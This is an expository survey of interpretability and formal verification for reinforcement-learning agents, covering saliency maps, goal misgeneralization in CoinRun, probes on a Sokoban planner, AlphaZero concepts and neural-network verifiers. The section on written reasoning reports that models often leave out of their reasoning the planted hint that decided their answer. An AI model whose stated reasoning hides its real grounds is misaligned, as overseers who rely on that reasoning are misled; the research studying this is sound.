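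Some agents need memory because a single observation does not show the whole situation. Saulières notes that engineers often provide it with recurrent networks, which carry numbers from one step to the next. Suppose a car's memory halves at every step and rises by 1 whenever the camera shows a pedestrian, and the car brakes while the memory is above 0.2. A pedestrian appears for one step and then walks behind a van. The memory falls from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so the car brakes for two more steps and then stops braking, although the camera shows the same empty road at all three steps. The current image alone cannot explain the change, so an explanation has to include earlier observations. Even a single yes-or-no observation has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible histories over 20 steps.

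Most of these difficulties would remain if the policy consisted of rules. A rule that says "brake when the obstacle is nearer than 30 m" is easy to read, but it does not show why training arrived at 30, which later rewards justified it, or which states the car will reach by following it. If a rule refers to memory, the reader must also know the history. Symbols with clear meanings and short rules would solve the problems of polysemantic units and too many pieces, respectively, but they would help much less in judging whether a policy is good over a long run.

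### How hard explanation questions are to compute

If people cannot inspect a network themselves, they might ask a computer to answer specific questions about its decisions. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares kinds of model by how hard it is for a computer to answer such questions. It considers models whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no. For a given question, it counts one kind of model as more interpretable than another if answering the question for the first kind belongs to an easier class of computational problems.

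An example policy brakes if the light is red, or if an obstacle is near and either the car is moving fast or the road is wet. When the light is green and the road is dry, it still brakes if the car is moving fast and an obstacle is near. Barceló and colleagues study three questions about such a decision.

The *minimum change required* is the smallest number of inputs that must change to reverse the decision. Here it is one, because the car would not brake if it were slow. The Court of Justice suggested a similar kind of explanation for credit scores.

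A *minimum sufficient reason* is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are. Here the set must include both that the obstacle is near and that the car is fast, because neither fact is enough alone.

*Counting completions* means fixing some inputs and counting how many combinations of the rest produce a yes. With the obstacle fixed as near, there are eight combinations of speed, road and light, and the car brakes in seven of them. It keeps going only if it is slow, the road is dry and the light is green.

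Barceló and colleagues compare three kinds of model. A free binary decision diagram is a flowchart of yes-or-no tests that never tests the same input twice on one path. Decision trees are the special case whose branches never rejoin. A perceptron is a linear model that compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. A multilayer perceptron is an ordinary ReLU network.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Multilayer networks |
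|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | PTIME | PTIME | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | PTIME | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a proposed sufficient reason | PTIME | PTIME | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | PTIME | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A problem is in PTIME if a computer can always solve it in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most experts believe none exists. For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample. Experts believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, and that #P-complete problems, which involve counting solutions, are harder still.

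Neural networks are hard to inspect because they can compute logical formulas. For inputs of 0 and 1, a unit that computes max(0, 1 − x) acts as NOT, and one that computes max(0, x + y − 1) acts as AND. Combining such units turns a logical formula into a network of similar size, so a general method for answering questions about networks would also have to solve hard problems about formulas. This is true even for networks with only a few layers. However, using a finer classification, Barceló and colleagues find that networks with 6 layers are more interpretable than networks with 36 when the question is the minimum change to an input that alters the output. This result requires weights with few digits and depends on a standard kind of assumption in complexity theory.

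The first three questions are easy to answer for linear models because each input has a fixed effect. To find the minimum change, a computer ranks the inputs by how much they contributed to the decision and reverses them from the top down until the decision changes. Counting is hard because it requires counting the sets of weights whose sum reaches the threshold. A computer can approximate this count efficiently for a linear model but, under standard assumptions, not for networks in general.

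Finding a minimum sufficient reason is hard even for decision trees. Every path through a tree gives a sufficient reason, because the tests on the path determine the outcome, but that reason may include irrelevant facts. Suppose a tree first tests whether the road is wet, and on both branches then tests whether an obstacle is near and whether the car is fast, braking if both are true. On a wet road, the path to braking lists three facts, but only the last two matter. This is easy to see in a small tree with two identical branches, but finding the shortest reason in a large tree may require comparing branches that are far apart, and every known method requires an enormous search in the worst case.

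Some simple questions about a tree are therefore hard for a computer to answer, but the practical effect is limited. Checking a reason is quick for trees, so a computer can start from the full path and drop facts one at a time, keeping only those without which the decision might change. Every fact in the resulting reason is needed, although a different set of facts might give a shorter one. The same procedure on a network requires solving a coNP-complete problem at each step. Trees are easier to analyze than networks on every question in the table, while the comparison between trees and linear models depends on the question.

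These are worst-case results, so a particular network may be much easier to analyze than they suggest. They also concern single decisions by a model with yes-or-no inputs, and so don't cover the long sequences of decisions that matter in reinforcement learning. Barceló and colleagues do not claim to measure what people understand. A computer can quickly count completions for a tree with a million branches, but no reader could understand that tree.

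### Whether readable weights make a network transparent

A neural network is hard to inspect even though nothing in it is hidden from its owner, who can read every weight, rerun any decision and change any input to see what happens. None of this is possible with a human brain. Access to the weights is useful, and formal proof relies on it. But while the weights determine the answers to an inspector's questions, finding those answers is separate work. Similarly, the product of two very large primes determines what the primes are, but nobody may be able to find them. Barceló and colleagues show that the smallest input change that would reverse a network's decision can be infeasible to compute, even though the weights fully determine it.

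*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that learned systems are often opaque in principle as well as in practice, because nobody may know which parts of the program came from human input and which from statistics in the data. This is a good reason to think that nobody can trace where a weight came from, but it does not show that nobody could ever work out what the network does with it. It seems safer to describe a network of fixed size as opaque in practice rather than in principle, and better tools could reduce that opacity.

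A long list of rules may be no easier to follow than a network, as Lipton points out, but it can still be more decomposable. Even with 50,000 rules, a reader can understand a condition such as "the obstacle is nearer than 30 m" without reading the other 49,999 rules. This advantage disappears if the rules refer to individual pixels.

Rules do not necessarily share the computational advantages of trees. Every input to a tree follows exactly one path, but several rules can apply at once in a set that says "brake if any of these conditions holds". Changing the fact that triggered one rule may therefore make no difference, because another still applies. Deciding whether such a set covers every possible input is coNP-complete, and it is a special case of checking a sufficient reason. Checking a sufficient reason is therefore as hard in the worst case for overlapping rules as for a neural network.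 An engineer can make this check easy by rewriting the rules as a tree, but the tree may be exponentially larger than the rules.

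## Experiments that look inside trained agents

The complexity results describe worst cases, so a particular trained agent may be easier to understand. To find out, researchers have trained agents, mostly on games, and examined what goes on inside them. Games suit this work because an experimenter can move an object or open a wall, rerun the same agent and see what it does differently.

### Saliency maps and what people read into them

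A saliency map is a picture of an agent's input with colour over the parts that most influence its output. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) presents such maps for agents that play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. Each agent's network outputs a score for each possible action (the actor) and an estimate of the reward still to come (the critic).

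To measure how much one spot on the screen matters, Greydanus and colleagues blur a small patch around it, feed the altered frame to the network and compare the new action scores with the old ones:

S = ½ · ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Here I is the original input, I′ is the same input with the patch blurred, π gives the list of action scores, and ‖…‖² is the sum of the squared differences. They repeat this at points five pixels apart across the screen, and make a separate map for the critic in the same way. They blur the patch because a plain grey square would add edges that the network might react to.

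The same calculation works on the braking policy if a small change to a number replaces the blur. At 30 m/s with an obstacle 40 m ahead, the score is −10. Moving the obstacle 1 m further away lowers the score to −11, so distance has a saliency of ½. Lowering the speed by 1 m/s leaves the score unchanged, so speed has a saliency of 0. An engineer who knows that faster cars need longer to stop would find that odd and might then discover the fault. But the result applies only to this state. At 10 m/s with an obstacle 5 m ahead, speed has a saliency of 2 and distance still has ½. Squaring the change in score also removes its sign, so the map would not show whether a greater distance makes the car more or less likely to brake.

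Greydanus and colleagues tested their saliency maps on agents with a deliberate flaw. They added pixels to the top of each frame that gave away an expert agent's most likely move, and trained new agents to copy the expert. Control agents saw random values in the same place. All the agents reached human-level scores or better, and nobody could tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The maps showed a clear difference in all three games, because the flawed agents depended on the hint pixels. When 31 students watched one agent of each kind play Breakout, 35.5% picked the control agent as the one with the more robust strategy. After they watched the same clips with saliency maps, 58.1% did. Those who changed their minds generally said that the other agent was looking at the dots.

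In this test the experimenters already knew the answer. It is harder to judge a map when nobody does. One of their Pong agents beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. While the agent lined up this shot, its own paddle was salient and the ball hardly at all. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that it had learned a fixed series of moves that works against this one predictable opponent. That is plausible, but they did not change the opponent's behaviour to see whether the shot would then fail. (In a different Pong agent, researchers later found a fault through readable concepts.)

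Few people who draw conclusions from saliency maps test them experimentally. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used the maps as evidence. Forty proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

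Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations by changing the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball gets behind it and knocks out many bricks in a row. The tunnel tends to be salient, and a popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, a tunnel in another place should be about as salient. But the tunnel became less salient when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks one way and more salient when they shifted them the other. Shifting the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern, so the agent was responding to something that depended on location.

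In Amidar, a maze game with enemies to avoid, saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero every few steps or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by differing amounts, usually because it died early, but the maps highlighted the score about as strongly as before. The maps had correctly identified the score as something that affected the agent's play, which few people would have suspected. But they could not show how the agent used the score, because they looked nearly the same whether it played well or badly.

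The results did not support the last explanation, that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies. Enemies close to the agent had looked more salient to someone viewing the maps, but moving them nearer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency.

These tests covered one type of agent in two games, and an agent might have learned to aim at tunnels on only one side. Still, they help explain why the hint-pixel experiment worked, since it concluded only that a certain part of the screen influenced the agent. Saying that an agent "aims at tunnels" adds a concept and a purpose that a saliency map doesn't show. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to come up with explanations, then testing those explanations with experiments. One natural test is to look for the change in the situation that would have led to a different action. Saulières notes that there is relatively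 little work on explanations of this kind in reinforcement learning.

### High scores for the wrong goal

An agent can score almost perfectly and still have learned something other than what its designers wanted. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents cope with levels they have not seen. The agent starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only thing that earns a reward.

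Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels of this kind and then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, going right had earned exactly the same reward as getting the coin. This is a real example of the problem with the obstacle that always stands behind a traffic cone. Testing on any number of additional levels of the original kind would not have revealed it.

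The fault was easy to fix once people knew about it. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned the right goal by continuing to train on levels with moved coins, without being told its reward on those levels. But all these remedies require someone to notice that the coin and the end of the level always go together. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. Faced with a red line and a yellow gem, they went for the gem 89% of the time, so they had learned the colour rather than the shape. Someone designing the training might not have thought of colour and shape as alternatives.

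The CoinRun agent may have learned to go right, or it may have learned to head for the wall at the end of each level. Langosco and colleagues first examined the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward. Over 950 images, its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. A kind of saliency map for the critic highlighted the wall at least as much as the coin. This suggests that the agent was heading for the wall. The researchers then made the wall permeable. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, so an agent that followed the critic would have stopped there or turned back. But in all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right.

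The actor and the critic had therefore learned different wrong goals. This limits the method Garnelo and colleagues used in 2016, which explained a move by looking up its value in the Q-function. Their explanation was faithful because their agent chose its actions by comparing those values. In an agent with a separate actor, the critic's estimates guide training but do not choose the action. Anyone who explained the CoinRun agent's behaviour from its critic would have wrongly concluded that its goal was to reach the wall.

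A readable rule would have exposed this fault quickly. A reviewer who saw "if the way is clear, move right" would probably ask why the rule didn't mention the coin. But learning rules instead of a network would not have prevented the fault, because nothing in the training levels favored a rule about coins.

### Probes and interventions

Moving the coin shows what an agent does in a new situation, but not what its network has computed. To investigate that, researchers often use a linear probe, a small classifier trained to detect a chosen concept from the activity of a network's units. They label many states according to the concept, for instance by whether the car is going faster than 20 m/s, then run the network on each state and record the activity of its units. They train the probe to predict the label from a weighted sum of the recorded numbers, and test it on new states. Detecting this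 concept in the braking policy would be easy, because h2 is above zero exactly when the speed is above 20 m/s.

A probe can be accurate even if the network does not use the concept, for example because the probe itself learned to compute the concept. This is less likely if the probe is simple. Another check is to compare it with a probe trained only on the raw input. If that probe predicts the concept equally well, the network may have contributed nothing.

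The concept may instead be present in the network but have no effect on its output. Suppose the braking policy had a third unit that measured rain, and the last line multiplied it by zero. A probe would detect rain perfectly, although rain could never make the car brake.

To rule this out, researchers intervene by changing the activity inside the network while leaving its input alone. In the crash at 30 m/s with the obstacle 40 m ahead, h1 is 20 and h2 is 10. If an engineer sets h2 to zero, the score becomes 20 − 0 − 10 = 10 and the car brakes. This shows that the policy uses h2 and that h2 kept the brake off. Changing the rain unit would have no effect.

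### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) may have made the most complete use of these methods on a reinforcement learning agent so far, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent is model-free, meaning its designers did not give it a component for predicting what its actions will do. Yet it does better when given extra time before its first move, as if it were planning.

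Bush and colleagues proposed two concepts that such an agent might use to plan. For each square of the board, the first is the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the second is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. The correct labels depend on what the agent does later, so researchers can assign them only after the level is over.

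The agent's memory is laid out as an 8 × 8 grid that matches the board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers. A probe given only the 32 numbers for one square predicted that square's label far better than a probe given the raw board. Also giving it the numbers for neighbouring squares hardly helped. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets, though some had gaps. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels the agent first marked out a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one.

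The agent also had to stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 levels. It ran three rounds of internal computation per step, so the pause gave it 15 extra rounds, over which the probes' predictions of its later behaviour steadily improved.

The results so far could still have been like the rain unit. To find out, Bush and colleagues built levels with a long route and a short route that the agent normally took. A trained probe has a list of 32 weights for each answer. Without changing the board, the researchers added the weights for "never" to the agent's memory of squares on the short route, and the weights for a direction to its memory of the square where the long route began. They counted a trial as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random weights of similar size in the same places.

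| What they redirected | Layer | Success with the probe's weights | Success with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's path | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| The agent's path | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| The agent's path | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| The path of a box | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| The path of a box | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| The path of a box | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each figure comes from five sets of weights, either separately trained or random, and 200 levels, which Bush and colleagues made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. Results for the random weights varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. This makes the first-layer result for boxes the least convincing, but the third-layer results leave little doubt that the agent acts on what the probes found.

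A Q-value merges the agent's future steps into one total. The Sokoban probes recover some of those steps, so an observer can see, for example, that the agent is walking left now to push a certain box up later.

The conditions were favourable, however, because the agent saw a symbolic description of the board, its memory had the same shape as the board, and researchers could infer from the rules of Sokoban which concepts to look for. Bush and colleagues report similar evidence in a different kind of network playing Sokoban and in an agent playing a simplified Pac-Man, but say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

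### Concepts that had no name

A probe needs labels, so it can only find concepts that someone has already thought of. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looked in AlphaZero for concepts that chess players might not have. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. It chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations.

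They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position they took the continuation that AlphaZero's search had chosen and several worse ones that it had rejected. They then looked for a direction in the network's activity, a list of weights v, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the network's activity along the chosen continuation and z⁻ its activity along a rejected one. Many directions can satisfy this, so they took the one whose weights had the smallest total size, which tends to set most of them to zero. The idea is that the chosen line has more of something than the rejected lines, and v measures how much.

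Schut and colleagues kept a candidate concept only if they could teach it to a weaker version of the network. They trained this student on positions that scored highly for the concept, then checked whether it picked AlphaZero's move in new positions of the same kind. This test, along with the choice of a student that did not already know the concept, eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. A novelty check, which compared AlphaZero's games with human games, removed 27.1% of the remainder.

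The researchers intervened on the network's activity to test whether such directions affect play, using known strategic themes from a set of chess puzzles rather than the new concepts. When they pushed the activity along the direction for a theme, the network solved more puzzles on that theme. The gain was largest for the directions that had passed the most accurate tests.

Finally, four leading grandmasters, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, tried to learn the new concepts. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. In one puzzle, a grandmaster had moved a bishop directly to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. The pawn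 move weakened the position around Black's king, which later let White sacrifice the queen and come out ahead.

All four players improved, but the numbers are small. Judging by the totals, three of the players probably had 12 puzzles per stage and the fourth had 16. If so, the fourth player's gain was one extra puzzle. Every player received the training, so the experiment can't show how much they would have gained from studying other strong games for the same time. The experiment with student networks did include a comparison, and the networks learned more from positions that illustrated the concept than from random ones.

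Schut and colleagues taught AlphaZero's concepts through examples because they had no words for them. They could relate a concept to familiar ideas such as space or king safety, but they did not produce a definition that someone could check against AlphaZero's moves. A grandmaster can learn a concept from such examples without being able to explain why the network made a given move.

### When the agent writes down its reasons

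Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Bush and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, a model trained largely in this way, which sometimes spots and corrects its own mistakes in its written reasoning. To a reader, this reasoning looks like an explanation of the answer.

A language model's written reasoning is more plausibly an explanation of its answer than the commentary in the system Lipton described, where a second model learned to comment on the first. Each word a language model writes becomes part of its input for the next, so the written reasoning can affect the answer. But the network also does a great deal of computation for every word, and nothing guarantees that all of it shows up in the text. The Sokoban agent formed, rejected and replaced whole plans without writing anything.

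Researchers can also use interventions to test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful account would mention it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. They also trained models on tasks that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to follow the hint almost every time, but in most of these tasks they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

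The rates apply to early 2025 models and to hints planted by the experimenters, so they do not carry over to newer models or other kinds of question. They show that a fluent and sensible chain of reasoning can leave out what decided the answer. An incomplete account can still help someone watching for misbehaviour, because a model may need to write down the steps of a difficult plan to carry it out. The absence of such steps is much weaker evidence that there is no plan.

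### How far this goes towards verification

These methods are most useful for explaining single decisions, provided that someone tests the explanation by intervention. Changing the Sokoban agent's internal plan changed its route, so the explanation "it went this way because it planned to push that box" gives a real cause, though it may not be the only one. A well-validated measure of influence might be enough for Regulation B. The GDPR, however, requires a firm to explain the procedure used, and the Amidar maps show how little such a measure can reveal about that procedure.

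These experiments explain only part of a policy. Bush and colleagues found two concepts that matter in one agent, but nobody has a list of everything else in its memory. An inspector who confirms that an agent uses ten concepts still does not know about an eleventh, and the fault may be there, as it was with the hint pixels and the wall in CoinRun. This is a serious gap compared with a short set of rules, which a reader can check in full.

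These experiments can show that an agent violates a specification, but none of them proves that an agent meets one. Langosco and colleagues exposed a failure in CoinRun just by moving the coin. Even if the agent had taken the coin in every level they tried, it could still have run past the coin in a level they hadn't tried.

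## Proving properties of neural policies

Unlike tests on further CoinRun levels, a formal proof covers every input in its range at once.

Suppose a certifier wants to know that the braking network brakes whenever the obstacle is at most 10 m away and the speed is at least 15 m/s. A computer has to show that the score stays above 0 for every d from 0 to 10 and every v from 15 to 30. The cheapest method feeds these ranges through the network in place of single numbers:

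- 2v − d lies between 30 − 10 = 20 and 60 − 0 = 60, so h1 lies between 20 and 60.
- v − 20 lies between −5 and 10, so h2 lies between 0 and 10.
- The score lies between 20 − 20 − 10 = −10 and 60 − 0 − 10 = 50.

These interval bounds neither prove nor disprove the property. They allow a negative score, but the lower bound of −10 combines the lowest h1, which requires a speed of 15 m/s, with the highest h2, which requires 30 m/s, and a car can't travel at both speeds at once.

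Splitting the speed range into two cases proves that the property holds. The first unit is on throughout the range, since its input is never below 20, so only h2 switches, at v = 20. Up to 20 m/s the score is 2v − d − 10, which has a minimum of 10 at v = 15 and d = 10. Above 20 m/s the score is 30 − d, which is never below 20.

A third method avoids the split by replacing h2 with a straight line. Between 15 and 30 m/s, h2 never rises above the line from 0 to 10, which is ⅔(v − 15). Putting the line in place of h2 shows that the score is at least

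2v − d − (4/3)(v − 15) − 10 = ⅔v − d + 10

and this is never below 10 in the range. Unlike the intervals, the formula remembers that both units depend on the same speed. In a large network, though, the gaps between the lines and the true outputs add up from layer to layer. When the bound becomes too loose, the computer splits the range at one of the undecided units and tries again on each half.

The same network still fails to brake at 30 m/s with an obstacle 40 m ahead, which the property does not cover.

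### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a computer cannot simply work through the list.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that avoids checking most of the cases by searching for a counterexample. For the braking property, a counterexample would be a distance and a speed within the range that give a score of 0 or less. If the network had no ReLUs, the search would involve only linear equations and inequalities, which the standard simplex method handles efficiently. To use the simplex method despite the ReLUs, Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows values that don't match. It finds values that satisfy the linear constraints, picks a unit whose output does not match its input, corrects it, and then fixes any linear constraints the correction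 has broken. Occasionally it has to assume that a unit is on or off, and it backtracks if the assumption leads to a contradiction. If every possibility ends in a contradiction, there is no counterexample and the property holds.

Verifying a neural network can still take an extremely long time. Katz and colleagues show that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every network. In their experiments, however, the search could ignore many of the units.

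Reluplex was tested on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that warns unmanned aircraft of possible collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs. It receives the speed and course of the aircraft and of an intruder, and scores five advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or a turn. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only very small networks, for example ones with a single layer of 10 to 20 units.

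Engineers trained the ACAS Xu networks to reproduce a very large table of scores in much less memory. They had already computed the table by dynamic programming, which works backwards through a model of how encounters unfold. The scores are expected future penalties, so the networks do the same job as a Q-function, but they learned from these precomputed scores rather than by trial and error.

Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that the networks always output "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never do so if it is close enough and on a collision course. They also proved that small changes to certain inputs would not alter the advisory. One reason they gave for developing such tools was the opacity of neural networks, since people cannot reason about a large network by hand and need a computer to do it. A year earlier, Garnelo and colleagues had drawn nearly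 the opposite conclusion from the same opacity.

### What verifiers could settle in 2026

Checking the ten original ACAS Xu properties once took anywhere from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. By 2026 these checks had become easy. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools each settled all 186 combinations of network and property, within a limit of 116 seconds per combination. The tools proved that the property held in 139 combinations and found counterexamples in the other 47.

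The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with case splitting. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition. Its results varied widely between sets of questions:

| Task | Weights in the network | Time limit per question | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisories | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
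| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifiers, questions chosen to be hard | not given | 6 min on average | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Road signs | 0.9–1.8 million | up to 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest in the table, but in some of the questions about it only a single pixel could change. Nobody proved anything about the road-sign networks, although the questions about them covered only three images per network.

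The questions about images are also much narrower than the ones about aircraft. A typical question is whether the network keeps its answer when every pixel of one picture changes slightly. A carmaker would rather prove that the car brakes for every pedestrian, but nobody can write "every pedestrian" as a range of pixel values.

One way round this is to put a second network in front of the controller to generate the camera image from a few meaningful numbers. Ladner and colleagues include such a controller for an aircraft moving along a taxiway. The inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading and two numbers that stand for other conditions. The verification tools had to prove that the controller's output stayed within a set margin of a simple linear formula. Nine tools settled all 60 questions, with proofs for 59 of them. An engineer could then use the formula to reason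 about the controller with a known limit on the error. However, the proofs cover only generated images, and the real camera may produce different ones.

Verifiers may contain mistakes. The organisers judged 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN to be wrong or to lack a valid counterexample. They recorded no such answers from Vibecheck, which came second and which its developers had produced in two months with an AI coding assistant. Many verifiers also model the network using exact arithmetic, while the computer that runs it rounds its results, so the two can disagree when a score is very close to the threshold. At present, a tool must supply any counterexample it finds, but it can report that a property holds without supplying the proof. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to output their proofs in a form that other programs can check.

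### From one decision to a whole journey

The proof shows that the braking network brakes whenever the obstacle is at most 10 m away and the speed is at least 15 m/s. But a car needs 14 m to stop from 15 m/s, so it hits the obstacle in every state the proof covers.

Proving that the car avoids the obstacle requires both the network and a model of the environment, which describes how distance and speed change after each action. A computer can then start with a set of possible states, work out every state that could follow, and repeat this for as many steps as required. Exact sets soon become too complicated, so the computer uses simpler sets that are slightly too large. The proof is still valid because these sets include every reachable state, but the excess can grow with every step.

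Suppose a car starts within 1 m of the centre of its lane, and its policy halves the offset at each step. After ten steps the car is within 1 mm of the centre. A crude method might bound the offset and the correction separately. The offset lies between −1 and 1 and the correction between −0.5 and 0.5, so the new offset lies between −1.5 and 1.5. Because this calculation leaves out the fact that the correction always points towards the centre, the bound grows at each step and reaches about 58 m after ten.

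Real tools use sets that preserve more of these connections, but the same thing still happens. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compared four tools on 12 control problems. None of the controllers had more than a thousand units or five hidden layers, and most problems lasted between one and 20 seconds of simulated time. The one problem that no tool solved as set was a spacecraft docking task with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. For 40 seconds, the spacecraft has to keep below a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target. It appeared to behave well in simulations, but in one tool the set of reachable states "explodes over time". Another tool found a proof only when the range of starting speeds was halved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty more to the curved speed limit than to the controller, which they consider fairly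 simple.

Frequent decisions make a policy even harder to verify. In the version of the cart-and-pole task CartPole that König and colleagues used, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds. Only one tool succeeded, and it had to shrink the range of each of the four starting values to 40% of its width, which left under 3% of the original set of starting states.

Another problem involved VerticalCAS, a system related to ACAS Xu that tells pilots to climb or descend. The pilot's aircraft is descending towards another one about 130 feet below, and has to stay more than 100 feet above or below it for ten seconds. The tools proved that it would at a descent rate of 19.5 feet per second, even if the pilot always chose the worst acceleration that the advisory allowed. At 22.5 feet per second they could prove it only for a pilot who always chose the middle option, and at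 25.5 they found violations for both kinds of pilot. Checking single advisories would not have shown which descent rates are safe, because that depends on how the aircraft and the pilot respond.

The way a policy is trained can make its properties much easier to prove. Sasaki and colleagues include two controllers of the same size for a robot that must avoid an obstacle. One was trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and the other on whole sets of nearby states at a time. One tool took 412 seconds to verify the first controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. Nothing suggests that the second network is easier for a person to understand.

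An invariant is a set of states that includes every starting state and no unsafe one, and that the system never leaves. Finding one proves the system safe without following it step by step. For the braking car, a natural candidate is the set of states from which it can still stop, where d is at least v²/16. To prove that the car never hits the obstacle, it is enough to check that one step from any state in the set stays in the set. The braking network fails this check. At 30 m/s the car needs 56.25 m to stop, so it can still stop when the obstacle is 57 m ahead. But the network does not brake there, and a tenth of a second later the obstacle is 54 m away, too close for the car to stop.

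A Lyapunov function can similarly show that a system settles at its target. It is a quantity, like energy, that falls at every step until the system gets there. In the lane example, the square of the offset falls to a quarter of its value at each step. Both methods reduce a question about an unlimited future to one about a single step, which existing verifiers handle well. In the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, two tools settled all 80 questions about a Lyapunov function for a simulated quadrotor, 68 of them with proofs. The controller, the function and the model of the quadrotor formed one network with only 275 weights. The model was itself a small network trained to approximate the quadrotor's motion, so the proofs apply to the real aircraft only as far as the approximation is accurate. Both methods also require a suitable invariant or Lyapunov function, and researchers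 often train another network to find one.

### Shields and REVEL

An invariant can also serve as a shield against unsafe actions. Suppose that every tenth of a second a program checks whether the car could still stop in time after the action the braking network has chosen. If not, the program brakes instead. At 30 m/s and 57 m from the obstacle, it overrides the network and the car stops in time. At 5 m/s the network never brakes, but the shield brakes while the car can still stop. The shield corrects both faults even if its designer didn't know about either.

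Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, use this idea during training, when an agent that learns by trial and error may try something dangerous. A shield fixed in advance can be so cautious that the agent learns little. Updating it means proving the new version safe every time, and the tools of 2020 could not verify a single one of their neural networks within half an hour. Their system, REVEL, never verifies the network at all. In state s it acts as follows:

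- If every state that could follow the network's action f(s) lies in the invariant φ, take f(s).
- Otherwise, take the shield's action g(s).

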